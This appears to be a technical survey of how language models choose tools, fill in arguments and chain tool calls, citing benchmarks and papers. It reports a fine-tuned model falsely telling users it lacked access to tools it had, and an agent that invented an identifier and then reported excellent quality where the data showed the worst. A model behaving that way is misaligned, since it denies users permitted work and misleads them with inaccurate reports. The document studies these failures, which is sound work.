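*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) also has an irrelevance category, in which none of the functions offered fits the request, so the model should not call any. Experts selected some of the benchmark's functions and requests, and users contributed others. The "non-live" part contains single requests that Patil et al. wrote, and a program compares the model's calls with reference answers.

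A model can do well on either test by always behaving the same way, so the two scores need to be read together. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on non-live calls because BFCL's software could not find a valid call in any of its answers.

Kovalenko and Redchych (October 2026) showed in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* how training data can upset this balance. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of their own examples and public tool-use data. It then succeeded on 99.4% of test tasks like those in its training, but its non-live score on BFCL fell from 88.0 to 31.4. On 374 of 400 simple Python requests it made no call, and in 255 of those answers it told the user it had no access to the tool it had been given.

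The researchers traced this to refusal templates, stock sentences such as "I don't have access to tools that...". About 780 of the conversations sampled from NVIDIA's public Nemotron-Agentic dataset contained such sentences, and the model had learned to use them for almost any request that looked like a calculation. They removed 1,751 public conversations with refusal templates, limited the number of examples that began without a call, and retrained the model. The non-live score recovered to 84.8.

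But the filter also removed the examples that taught the model when to decline. The model's irrelevance score was 75.0, compared with 88.8 before any training. It called a tool for the internal rate of return when asked for the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked for compound interest. A weather assistant would make the same mistake if it answered a question about pollen by calling `get_weather`.

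Replacing 1,500 public examples with near misses, in which the available tools were on the right topic but could not do the job, raised the irrelevance score to 89.6 and the non-live score to 86.7. However, the model also became less likely to ask before taking irreversible actions. Adding examples in which the needed tool was missing did not help. All the models in the study had at most four billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

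### Where the leaderboard stands

BFCL is now in its fourth version, which tests multi-turn conversations, web search and memory as well as single requests. The simplest single requests no longer distinguish well between models. Before any extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 95.5% on simple Python calls and 94.5% on choosing among several functions.

Multi-turn conversations are harder. In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych reported their own tests of 13 models on this part. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, averaged 70.1%, compared with 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Their $100 budget did not cover larger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so these scores do not show the best that current models can do.

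The scoring helps explain how such a small model came first. After each turn, BFCL checks whether the simulated services are in the right state and whether the expected results have appeared. It doesn't penalize unnecessary calls if they leave the state unchanged or if the model undoes their effects. A model fails the turn if it stops to ask a question where the reference answer includes a call. When Kovalenko and Redchych also counted any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write as a failure, Sonnet 5.5 led by 59.1% to 53.6%.

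## Filling in arguments, and what happens when one is missing

Once the model has chosen `get_weather`, it has to write a value for `location`. If the user asks about Lyon, the value comes from the user's own words. If the user asks about the weather "where I am", it comes from an earlier result, the city that `get_location` returned. When neither the conversation nor a result contains a place, the model has to ask for one or guess. (It may also guess if it writes both calls at once, before `get_location` has returned anything.)

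Anthropic's New York example is a guess of this kind. The user asks only "What's the weather?", `location` is a required field, and Claude may write this call:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "input": {"location": "New York, NY", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}
```

Both arguments are guesses, but the call is identical to one for a user who had asked about New York in Fahrenheit, so the application can't detect the guesses. The weather service will return an accurate report for New York, and a user in Chicago will notice the mistake only if the answer names the city. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to recognise that the place is missing and ask for it. Sonnet sometimes asks, especially when a prompt tells it to think before writing a call.

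Even when the user supplies the information, it may not be in the form the tool needs. If someone asks about "the Big Apple", the model can write "New York, NY" from general knowledge. It can't fill in a customer number or a factory's own code for a machine this way, because its training text is unlikely to contain them.

### Why models guess

Language models may invent missing arguments because they are trained to continue text. The characters `"location": "` are nearly always followed by a place name, and a question to the user is unlikely to follow. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Learning to Ask*, but they did not test it by varying the training. Their results suggest that it is incomplete. All the models they tested had learned to predict text, but when requests lacked key information, GPT-4 asked the right question 74% of the time and o3-mini never did.

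Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument. They prove that a model fitted closely to a body of text will tend to produce some false statements even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Anyone could use a model that writes only valid statements to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so writing must be at least as hard as judging. Leaving out some correction terms,

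error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

A model can't judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has learned them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a proof predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The proof does not depend on next-word prediction. It concerns factual statements rather than tool calls, but a user's unstated city is similar because the model has no pattern to infer it from.

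This explains why a model makes errors, but not why it doesn't ask a question instead. For that, Kalai and colleagues point to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess at the user's city has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while a question earns none, so guessing pays however small p is. Suppose instead that a wrong answer cost w points. Guessing would then pay only if

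p − w(1 − p) > 0, which means p > w / (1 + w).

With w = 1, the model would need to be more than 50% sure. Tool-calling benchmarks can create the same incentive. For example, the Berkeley leaderboard fails a model for stopping to ask.

Some direct evidence suggests that later training discourages questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined how often models used "grounding acts", such as clarifying questions, that help two speakers check they understand each other. After one common kind of training on human preferences, models used them 7% less on average. In the two training datasets the researchers checked, only 11.83% and 18.35% of samples had an assistant reply containing a question.

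Models may also notice that a request is unclear and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so that figure overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity. When given only the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and had no tools. But if models can partly detect ambiguity and just lack a reason to mention it, a prompt that tells them to ask should help, and it does in tests with tools.

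### From malformed calls to wrong values

The following calls all contain errors. In the first four, the user has asked about the weather in Austin, and in the last, the user has not named a place.

| Error | Arguments | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | `{"city": "Austin, TX"}` | Yes |
| Wrong type | `{"location": 78701}` | Yes |
| Missing argument | `{}` | Yes |
| Wrong value | `{"location": "Boston, MA"}` | No |
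| Invented value | `{"location": "New York, NY"}` | No |

Several kinds of argument error recur across the research. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. One lists wrong values, names and types among seven kinds of tool-use error, and another adds missing and invented parameters. Some researchers call an invented argument a "functional hallucination" because it results in a plausible but wrong action instead of a false statement.

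Strict mode prevents the first three errors in the table, and models now make them fairly rarely even without it. Wrong values are more common. In Karumuri and colleagues' test scenarios, which a small Gemini model wrote, the judge model rated the arguments fully correct in 42% of 391 records, partly correct in 57% and entirely wrong in 1%. The weakest point was the value in 223 records, the type in 31, missing arguments in 16 and the name in 11.

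Those counts overlap, because the judge had instructions to mark down the type, format and relevance of any argument with a wrong value. The order is probably right, though, since value errors were also the most common, by a factor of four to five, with a judge model from a different company.

A model can choose the right tool and still write the wrong value. In the server for Git, for example, seven tools have a parameter called `ref`, which means the starting point in one tool, the version to compare against in another, and the object to display in a third. A value that is right for one of these tools can therefore be valid but wrong for another.

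### An empty result read as good news

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an invented value that led to a false report. While developing a system for analysing factory data, he asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The model, Qwen3-32B, called a tool with the station identifier `BOND-1`, which did not exist. The correct identifier was `S4`. The database returned no rows, which the agent took to mean "no failures recorded". It reported that the station's quality was excellent, but the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

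Chethan then measured how often this happened by asking the same model 12 ordinary questions about each of six simulated operations, including a drug factory and a warehouse. When the tools accepted any string as an identifier, the model invented one in 31 of 72 calls (43%). Typical inventions were `TABLET-PRESS-1` and `CNC-BAY-A`. Only 14 calls returned correct results. The paper is inconsistent about 27 calls that returned nothing. The text includes them in the 31 inventions, but the table lists them separately.

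A type check would have accepted all the invented identifiers. The model also had little chance of getting them right, because the questions used everyday names and a free-text parameter doesn't list the codes. The same thing would happen with a weather service that accepts only its own station codes.

### Asking the user

The obvious remedy for a missing argument is to ask the user for it. Wang and colleagues built an early test of this behavior, NoisyToolBench, around requests such as "How is today's weather", which doesn't name a place. To find out how requests go wrong, they had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real services. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% had several possible meanings.

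The researchers then turned 200 clear requests into faulty ones and tested each model with and without an added prompt. The prompt told the model to check, before each call, whether it had everything the tool needed, and to ask the user if it did not. These are some of the results for requests with missing information:

| Model | Asked the right question | With the added prompt | Made the right calls | With the added prompt |
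|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

The prompt had the largest effect on the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever asked questions without it. With the prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question 90% of the time but reached the right final answer only 36% of the time. It also asked an average of 0.62 unnecessary questions per request. On a separate set of clear requests, the prompt did not reduce performance.

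All these models are out of date, and a test made up only of faulty requests can't show whether a model asks too many questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by testing 17 newer models on tasks written in pairs that differ in one detail. In the missing-parameter category, one request contains everything the agent needs and the other leaves something out. To pass, a model must complete the first task and, on the second, either ask for the missing detail or decline. A model that always acts or always asks scores zero.

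On missing parameters, scores ranged from 34.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 60.5%. Among pairs where the model had completed the full request, Claude Opus 4.7 refrained from acting on 73.0% of the incomplete requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 67.5%, a smaller difference than Anthropic's documentation suggests. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so this gap amounts to one or two tasks. Both Claude models now have newer versions.

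Liu and colleagues also tested seven other reasons to hold back, such as conflicting instructions. Across all eight, models were no more cautious when a wrong guess could do more damage. They held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

A model also has to ask about the right thing. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), Tang, Fan and colleagues gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some of the facts missing. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. The models could ask questions, but they uncovered only 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan. They also uncovered 32–41% of similar facts that made no difference, so their questions were poorly targeted.

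*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes training agents with a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. In its example, the agent asks a question after a tool call fails because information is missing. Waiting for a failure would not help in the New York case, because the call succeeds.

An agent can also do something between asking and silently guessing. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that go ahead while asking, and agents that go ahead on an assumption, which they may or may not mention. For a weather lookup, going ahead and mentioning the assumption is often reasonable. If the agent replies "It's 72°F in New York. Are you somewhere else?", a wrong guess does the user little harm. This would be a poor choice for a bank transfer,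 or for an agent that runs overnight with no user to correct it.

### Closed lists and lookup tools

If a parameter has only a few valid values, the schema can list them. When Chethan replaced free text with closed lists of identifiers, invented values fell from 31 to zero and all 72 calls returned correct results. His lists also included information about each item, such as which station does the bonding. He did not test plain lists, but he expects they would have removed most of the invented values. With a plain list of `S1` to `S6`, the model would still have to guess which one is the bonding station.

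A closed list also can't stop the model from choosing the wrong item. If a user asks about a station that does not exist, a model limited to six codes will still pick one of them unless the developer adds an option such as "unknown". Long lists also take up space in the context window. Chethan's station lists had 6 or 14 entries, but a list of every city a weather service covers would be far too long.

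Software can keep the full list instead and check each call against it. In Chethan's system, the software rejects a call with `BOND-1` before it reaches the database and returns the valid identifiers, and the model tries again with `S4`. The model gets an error it can correct rather than a misleading empty result. The check catches only values that don't exist, so "New York, NY" would pass.

With a lookup tool, the model can find a missing value before it makes the call. A `find_station` tool could take "bonding station" and return `S4`, just as `get_location` supplies a city. The lookup adds another request to the model and another result that could be wrong. A search may return several matches, as it would for "Portland". And `get_location` can report only where the user seems to be, which doesn't help if the user is asking about next week's trip.

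### Values the application already has

Sometimes the application already has the value of an argument, such as a temperature unit saved in the user's settings. If the developer removes the `unit` field from the tool definition and has the code supply the value, the model can't get it wrong.

*Ask Now, Use Later*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), provides the closest evidence for this approach. They created 20 simulated users with 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded events, which the users revealed only if asked. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, first helped these users with everyday tasks and could ask about their preferences. Later, when the users were offline, the models faced tasks in which the right action depended on one of those preferences. In many of these tasks, the models had to put the right identifier in a tool call.

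By default, the models rarely asked for the relevant preference. When Wu and colleagues supplied it, accuracy rose by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Prompting the models to ask for it produced at most 15.5% of that gain. The gain was this large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that a trial agent passed with the preference and failed without it. They also gave the preference to the model as text, which the model could misread. Code that fills in the argument directly avoids that risk.

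Stored values can be out of date. A saved home city is a sensible default on most days, but it is wrong when the user is travelling, and users also ask about other places. The tool therefore still needs a location field, even though it can drop the unit field. A reasonable design is to make location optional, have the code use the saved city when the model leaves it out, and name the city in the result so that the user can spot a mistake.

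### The "input required" result

The tools themselves can also ask for a missing value. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server does this with a result of type `input_required`. The specification's sample does this for `get_weather`, although it oddly asks for the user's GitHub username. Adapted to a missing city, the main part of the result would look like this:

```json
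{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "place": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {
       "mode": "form",
       "message": "Which city do you want the weather for?",
       "requestedSchema": {
         "type": "object",
         "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"}},
         "required": ["city"]}}}},
 "requestState": "a1b2c3"}
```

The application shows the question to the user as a form, then repeats the call under a new request number:

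```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {},
 "inputResponses": {
   "place": {"action": "accept", "content": {"city": "Lyon, France"}}},
 "requestState": "a1b2c3"}
```

The model doesn't have to write a second call, so it can't miscopy the answer. The server can use `requestState` to store whatever it needs to resume the work, and the application must return it unchanged. *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows the application to get the answer "from the user or other sources", so it could supply a saved city without showing a form. If part of the answer is missing, the server should ask again instead of returning an error.

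The server may request input only in ways the application has said it supports, and it can't assume that it will get an answer. Whether it sends a request depends on the tool's schema. If `location` is a required field, the model may fill it with "New York, NY" even when the user hasn't named a place. The server then receives a complete call, so it doesn't request the location. To benefit from the new result type, a developer has to make the field optional and use its description to tell the model to omit it when the user hasn't named a place.

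## Passing one tool's output to the next

A missing value can come from the user, but in a chain of tool calls it usually comes from an earlier tool result and has to be passed into the next call.

To compare the ways of doing this, suppose that the weather service accepts only coordinates. The developer adds a third tool, `geocode`, which turns a place name into a latitude and longitude. The question "What is the weather like where I am?" now takes three calls, each of which depends on the one before. `get_location` returns `{"city": "San Francisco, CA"}`, and `geocode` returns this:

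```json
{"results": [{"name": "San Francisco, California, United States",
              "latitude": 37.7749, "longitude": -122.4194}]}
```

The second call takes the city as an argument, and the third takes the two coordinates. The model can copy each value into the call or write a marker that the application replaces with the value. A tool can also return a short identifier that stands for stored data, or the model can write a program that calls all three tools.

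### Copying from one turn to the next

Copying needs nothing beyond the ordinary loop. The model reads the result of `geocode` and writes the next call:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "input": {"latitude": 37.7749, "longitude": -122.4194}}
```

The model reads every value before using it, so it may notice if `geocode` has matched the wrong Portland. But it also has to write out every digit again. If it drops the minus sign from the longitude, the call is still valid, but the forecast will be for a point in the Yellow Sea.

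Copying also makes the model read the same text many times. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, worked out how this cost grows. In a simplified version of their formula, B is the number of tokens in the instructions, tool definitions and question, and r is the number that each call and its result add. Three calls take four requests, so the model reads

4B + (1 + 2 + 3)r = 4B + 6r tokens.

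For n calls, the total is (n + 1)B + n(n + 1)r/2, so the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Caching reduces the computation needed for the repeated text, but the model still has to run once for every call.

### Placeholders

The model can avoid most of this by planning the whole chain before it has any results. It writes a placeholder for each missing value, and the application fills it in later.

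An early example is *HuggingGPT* (2023), a system in which ChatGPT plans tasks for other AI models. Each task has an `id`, a `dep` list of the tasks it depends on, and an `args` field for its inputs, which can come from the user's request or from the outputs of earlier tasks. A task starts only after every task in its `dep` list has finished.

Xu and colleagues used `#E1`, `#E2` and so on for the results of successive steps. In their notation, the weather chain would look roughly like this:

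```text
#E1 = Location[current user]
#E2 = Geocode[#E1]
#E3 = Weather[#E2]
```

One model call, the Planner, writes the whole plan. Ordinary software then runs the tools, and a second model call, the Solver, reads the plan and all the results and writes the answer. With B and r as above, the model reads about 2B + 3r tokens instead of 4B + 6r. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 averaged 1,986 tokens per question this way, compared with 9,795 for ReAct, and was slightly more accurate (42.4% against 40.8%). Across six benchmarks, Xu and colleagues report 64% fewer tokens and a 4.4 percentage point gain in accuracy.

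*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) uses `$1` and `$2` as placeholders for earlier results and adds parallel execution. Its example question is how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. The searches for the two values don't depend on each other, so the software runs them at the same time, then puts both results into the third step and runs it. The method was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct on HotpotQA and 3.7 times as fast on a film recommendation task. Parallel execution wouldn't speed up the weather chain, because its calls have to run in order.

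An agent can't always plan every call at the start. When a user asks for a museum if it rains and a park if it doesn't, the later calls depend on the forecast. Kim and colleagues handle such cases by sending the intermediate results back to the planner, which generates a new set of calls.

Both `#E2` and `$2` stand for the whole output of a step, which is no use to a tool that needs a latitude as a number. Later notations can point to one field. In NESTFUL, a benchmark from 2024, each call has a label, and `$var_1.result$` refers to the `result` field of the call labelled `var_1`. Kovalenko and Redchych use a path that can also go into lists, such as `$1.events[0].id` for the identifier of the first event that call 1 returned. An asterisk in the brackets collects a field from every item in a list. The whole weather chain then fits in one response from the model:

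```json
[{"name": "get_location", "arguments": {}},
 {"name": "geocode", "arguments": {"query": "$1.city"}},
 {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {
   "latitude": "$2.results[0].latitude",
   "longitude": "$2.results[0].longitude"}}]
```

These references can only select a value, so they can't add two numbers or choose the warmer of two cities. Kovalenko and Redchych accept this limit because the plan stays within the ordinary format for tool calls, and software can analyse it before anything runs.

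A model may need training to use such a notation. Before training, Qwen3-4B never wrote a reference, even though its instructions mentioned the feature. After training, it completed the test tasks about equally well with references and with one call at a time, but it needed 25% fewer model calls and 23% fewer prompt tokens with references.

### How the executor runs a plan

The software that carries out a plan is called an executor. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a plan as a graph. Each call is a point, and an arrow runs from call i to call j if j needs the result of i. The arrows can't form a loop, because each call in the loop would be waiting for another and none could start.

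A slightly larger question shows why the graph is useful. To answer "Is it warmer here than in Lyon?", the model might write five calls:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_location` | none | nothing |
| 2 | `geocode` | `$1.city` | call 1 |
| 3 | `geocode` | "Lyon, France" | nothing |
| 4 | `get_weather` | coordinates from `$2` | call 2 |
| 5 | `get_weather` | coordinates from `$3` | call 3 |

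The executor then works through these steps:

1. Find the references. It searches every argument, including nested lists and objects, and rejects any reference to a call that doesn't exist.
2. Build the graph. It draws an arrow for each reference. Kovalenko and Redchych also add an arrow when one call changes data that a later call reads or changes, even if neither refers to the other. A call that lists calendar events must wait for an earlier call that creates one.
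3. Order the calls. Calls that need nothing form the first level, calls that need only the first level form the second, and so on. If some calls are left over and none of them can start, the plan contains a loop and the executor rejects it.
4. Substitute values. Before running a call, it follows each path into the stored results and replaces the placeholder with the value it finds. If the placeholder is the whole argument, a number should stay a number.
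5. Check types. It compares the completed arguments with the tool's input schema.
6. Run the calls in the level, store their results and return to step 4 for the next level.

Here, calls 1 and 3 form the first level, calls 2 and 5 the second, and call 4 the third. Suppose `get_location` takes 0.2 seconds, `geocode` 0.3 and `get_weather` 0.5. Running the calls one after another takes 1.8 seconds. Running them level by level takes 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3 seconds, because each level lasts as long as its slowest call. Kim and colleagues' software starts each call as soon as its own inputs are ready, which would reduce the total to 1.0 second, the time for calls 1, 2 and 4.

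The type check has to come after substitution because the arguments the model writes often violate the schema. `get_weather` requires a number for `latitude`, but `"$2.results[0].latitude"` is a string. For the same reason, strict mode would prevent the model from writing the placeholder. A developer who wants both strict mode and placeholders has to give the model a schema that also permits placeholders, and keep the original schema for step 5.

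### Where a reference breaks

| Fault | Example | What a careless executor does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field path | `$2.results[0].lat`, but the field is `latitude` | Sends null or the text of the placeholder |
| Empty list | `$2.results[0].latitude`, but `geocode` found no match | Does the same |
| Wrong type | `geocode` returned `"37.7749"` as a string | Sends a string where the tool needs a number |
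| Failed call | `$1`, but `get_location` returned "Error: permission denied" | Asks `geocode` to find a place with that name |
| Guessed value | `get_weather` with New York's coordinates, in the same response as `get_location` | Runs both calls |

A model can easily get a field path wrong because it writes the path before reading the result. It needs to know the structure of the output in advance, but ordinary tool definitions often leave this out. If the path doesn't exist in the output, the executor should stop the call and return an error listing the fields it found, so the model can correct the path.

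An empty list needs a different message, since the path is right but there is no value. The model might try `geocode` again with "San Francisco" instead of "San Francisco, CA". A path with an asterisk is more dangerous because `$2.results[*].name` on an empty list gives another empty list, which may be a valid argument, and the chain can then run to the end without finding anything.

The type check catches a string in place of a number, and the executor can sometimes convert the string safely. But if the model puts the longitude in the latitude field, the value still has the right type, and only a range check might catch the error.

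When a call fails, the executor should skip every call that depends on it, then return the original error and a list of the skipped calls. Calls on other branches can still run, so a failure of `get_location` need not stop the lookup for Lyon. This only works if the executor can tell that the call failed. If the error arrives as ordinary text, the executor will substitute it for `$1` like any other value.

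In the last row, the model has written dependent calls together without using placeholders. Anthropic's 2025 documentation warned that this is likely if a prompt tells Claude to call all its tools at once, because Claude will guess the arguments that depend on earlier results. For example, the application might receive "Austin, TX" from `get_location` and a weather report for New York. It can compare the two places and ask the model to check when they differ, but it can't reject every mismatch, because a user might ask both where they are and what the weather is in New York. The simplest way to prevent guessed arguments is to leave out the instruction to call every tool at once.

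### Handles

A handle keeps the data where it is. Instead of coordinates, `geocode` could return this:

```json
{"place_id": "p_81", "name": "San Francisco, California, United States"}
```

The model then calls `get_weather` with `"place_id": "p_81"`, and the server looks up the coordinates it stored. The model has only a few characters to copy and can still read the name of the place. If it writes an identifier that doesn't exist, the server can return an error, whereas a slightly wrong latitude would go unnoticed. But if it writes `p_18` and that identifier also exists, the server will return the weather for the wrong place. Long random identifiers make this mistake very unlikely, but they are harder to copy. A placeholder such as `$2.place_id` removes the need to copy the identifier.

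A handle adds little when a result is only three numbers, but it is more useful when the result is large, such as a year of hourly readings. Many agent systems now save a long tool result to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview. This uses fewer tokens, but the model then has to select which file to open and what to read.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, measured the harm this can do. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. Its reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the tool result contained the report, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary. In another, it contained only a table of contents, and the agent could open the report to read specific lines.

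An agent could also ask the simulator to write chosen values to a second file, with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The options included 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 read the second file without ever opening the report, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find out where each answer went wrong. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

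| | Report in the result | Report in a file | Report in a file, with an instruction to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 67.7% | 58.0% | 66.8% |

The agent computed the right value about as often with either kind of delivery, but it was less likely to give that value as its answer when the report was in a file. Zhang and colleagues also stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that same point with each kind of delivery. Putting the report in a file still lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points.

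Poor rounding was only part of the problem. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, and they still chose the truncated value in about 70% of the cases where rounding mattered. Telling them the report was the authoritative source almost entirely stopped them from skipping it. Putting the report directly in the result whenever it fit also worked, and required no knowledge of the simulator.

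The effect depended on the model. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in about 40% of its runs but had no measurable loss overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped it. The questions were also unusually sensitive to small errors, because the wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit. A 0.1°C error in a weather answer would do no harm. But an agent faces the same choice between sources if it has both a stored forecast and its own summary of it, and the tool result should then include an instruction on which one to use.

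### Tool programs

A program can carry values exactly and also do the work that placeholders can't, such as arithmetic, loops and conditions. With Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude would answer the weather question by writing Python like this:

```python
import json

city = json.loads(await get_location({}))["city"]
places = json.loads(await geocode({"query": city}))["results"]
best = places[0]
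print(await get_weather({"latitude": best["latitude"],
                         "longitude": best["longitude"]}))
```

Anthropic runs the program in an isolated container. When the program reaches `get_location`, it pauses, and the application receives a `tool_use` block with an added `caller` field that identifies the program. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues until the next call. At the end, Claude reads only what the program printed. The application still sends four requests, as it does with copying, but Claude runs only twice, once to write the program and once to write the answer.

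OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* works in much the same way but uses JavaScript:

```javascript
const { city } = await tools.get_location({});
const { results } = await tools.geocode({ query: city });
const { latitude, longitude } = results[0];
text(JSON.stringify(await tools.get_weather({ latitude, longitude })));
```

The program has no direct internet access and can reach the outside world only through the tools in the request. It keeps nothing after it finishes. With both providers, the developer uses the `allowed_callers` field to choose which tools a program may call.

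A program, like a placeholder, has to refer to a result's fields before the model has read any result. OpenAI therefore lets developers add an `output_schema` field, which its ordinary format lacks, to the definitions of tools that programs call. If the structure of a result isn't known in advance, OpenAI advises letting the model call the tool directly. Anthropic asks developers to describe the output format in the tool's description. It doesn't support strict mode for tools that programs call, so the application should check the arguments itself.

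The savings are largest when the tools return much more data than the answer needs. In Anthropic's example, a user asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context window. A program can instead add up each person's expenses, compare them with the limit and print only the names of the two or three people who exceeded it. In tests that Anthropic published in November 2025, programs reduced average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on one internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

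Anthropic's current documentation also reports that programs reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, programs raised the cost by about 8% and scores didn't change. The model has to write the program and the container has to start, and small tool results leave few tokens to save. OpenAI gives no figures and recommends comparing both methods on one's own tasks.

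The weather chain is a borderline case. Its three dependent calls need no judgement between them, which favours a program, but their results are tiny, so copying is probably good enough for one city. A program would make more sense for finding the warmest of 50 cities.

### What the model doesn't read

Suppose the user has mentioned being in Oslo, but `get_location` returns "Ashburn, VA", the location of their company's network. A model that copies values into the next call itself has both places in its context, so it can detect the conflict. The Python program above passes Ashburn straight to `geocode` and prints only the weather, so neither Claude nor the user can tell which city the temperature is for.

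The same program always takes the first match from `geocode`, even if the city is "Portland" and the list contains several Portlands. Plans with placeholders have the same weakness if they use `results[0]`, although in ReWOO and in Kovalenko and Redchych's system the model receives the intermediate results at the end.

A better program would print the detected city, the matched place and the weather together, which would use a few dozen tokens. If there is more than one match, it could also print the list and stop. The model would then choose a match, or ask the user, before calling `get_weather` directly.

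OpenAI likewise recommends programs when the flow of data is predictable, and direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. It also prefers direct calls for actions that change data or need approval, and for answers that must preserve citations. Fixing the calls in advance can also limit the harm from hostile text in a result, unless the program runs that text as code. Anthropic warns that tool results arrive as strings and may contain commands.

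### How well models write nested calls

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,861 tasks for testing calls that use the results of earlier calls. Of these tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that need an average of 5.1 calls to a set of 40 tools. The other 446 use Python functions and need an average of 2.1 calls.

One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half the area of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The reference answer finds the area of the poster, divides it by 2, divides the result by π and takes the square root. The second call looks like this:

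```json
{"name": "divide", "label": "var_1",
 "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_0.result$", "arg_1": 2}}
```

The model writes the whole sequence of calls at once. Software then runs it and compares the result with the known answer, which here is 1.3564. The benchmark's "win rate" is the share of tasks in which every call runs and the final answer is right. "Full accuracy" is stricter and requires the same calls as the reference, so a model that gets the right answer with different calls fails.

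With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, had the highest win rate, 60%. GPT-4o's full accuracy was 28%, and DeepSeek-V3's was 29%. With only one example, DeepSeek-V3's win rate fell to 43% and its full accuracy to 9%, while GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. Much of DeepSeek-V3's difficulty therefore lay in learning the notation. Size alone didn't help much. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, won 14% of the tasks, compared with 25% for Hammer2.0, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for tool calling.

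Popescu and colleagues tested small models on NESTFUL in 2026. The best was Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token and had a win rate of 37.1% after training on tool calls. Qwen3-8B reached 34.5%, compared with 7.3% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. Basu and colleagues had measured 6% to 11% for that Llama model, so the two tests seem about equally hard, and small models have improved a lot. These results don't show how today's largest models would do.

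Qwen3-8B's other scores show that small models still have more trouble connecting calls than choosing functions. It almost always chose the right functions, scoring 0.979 out of 1, but it scored 0.774 for parameters and matched the full reference sequence in only 24.6% of tasks.

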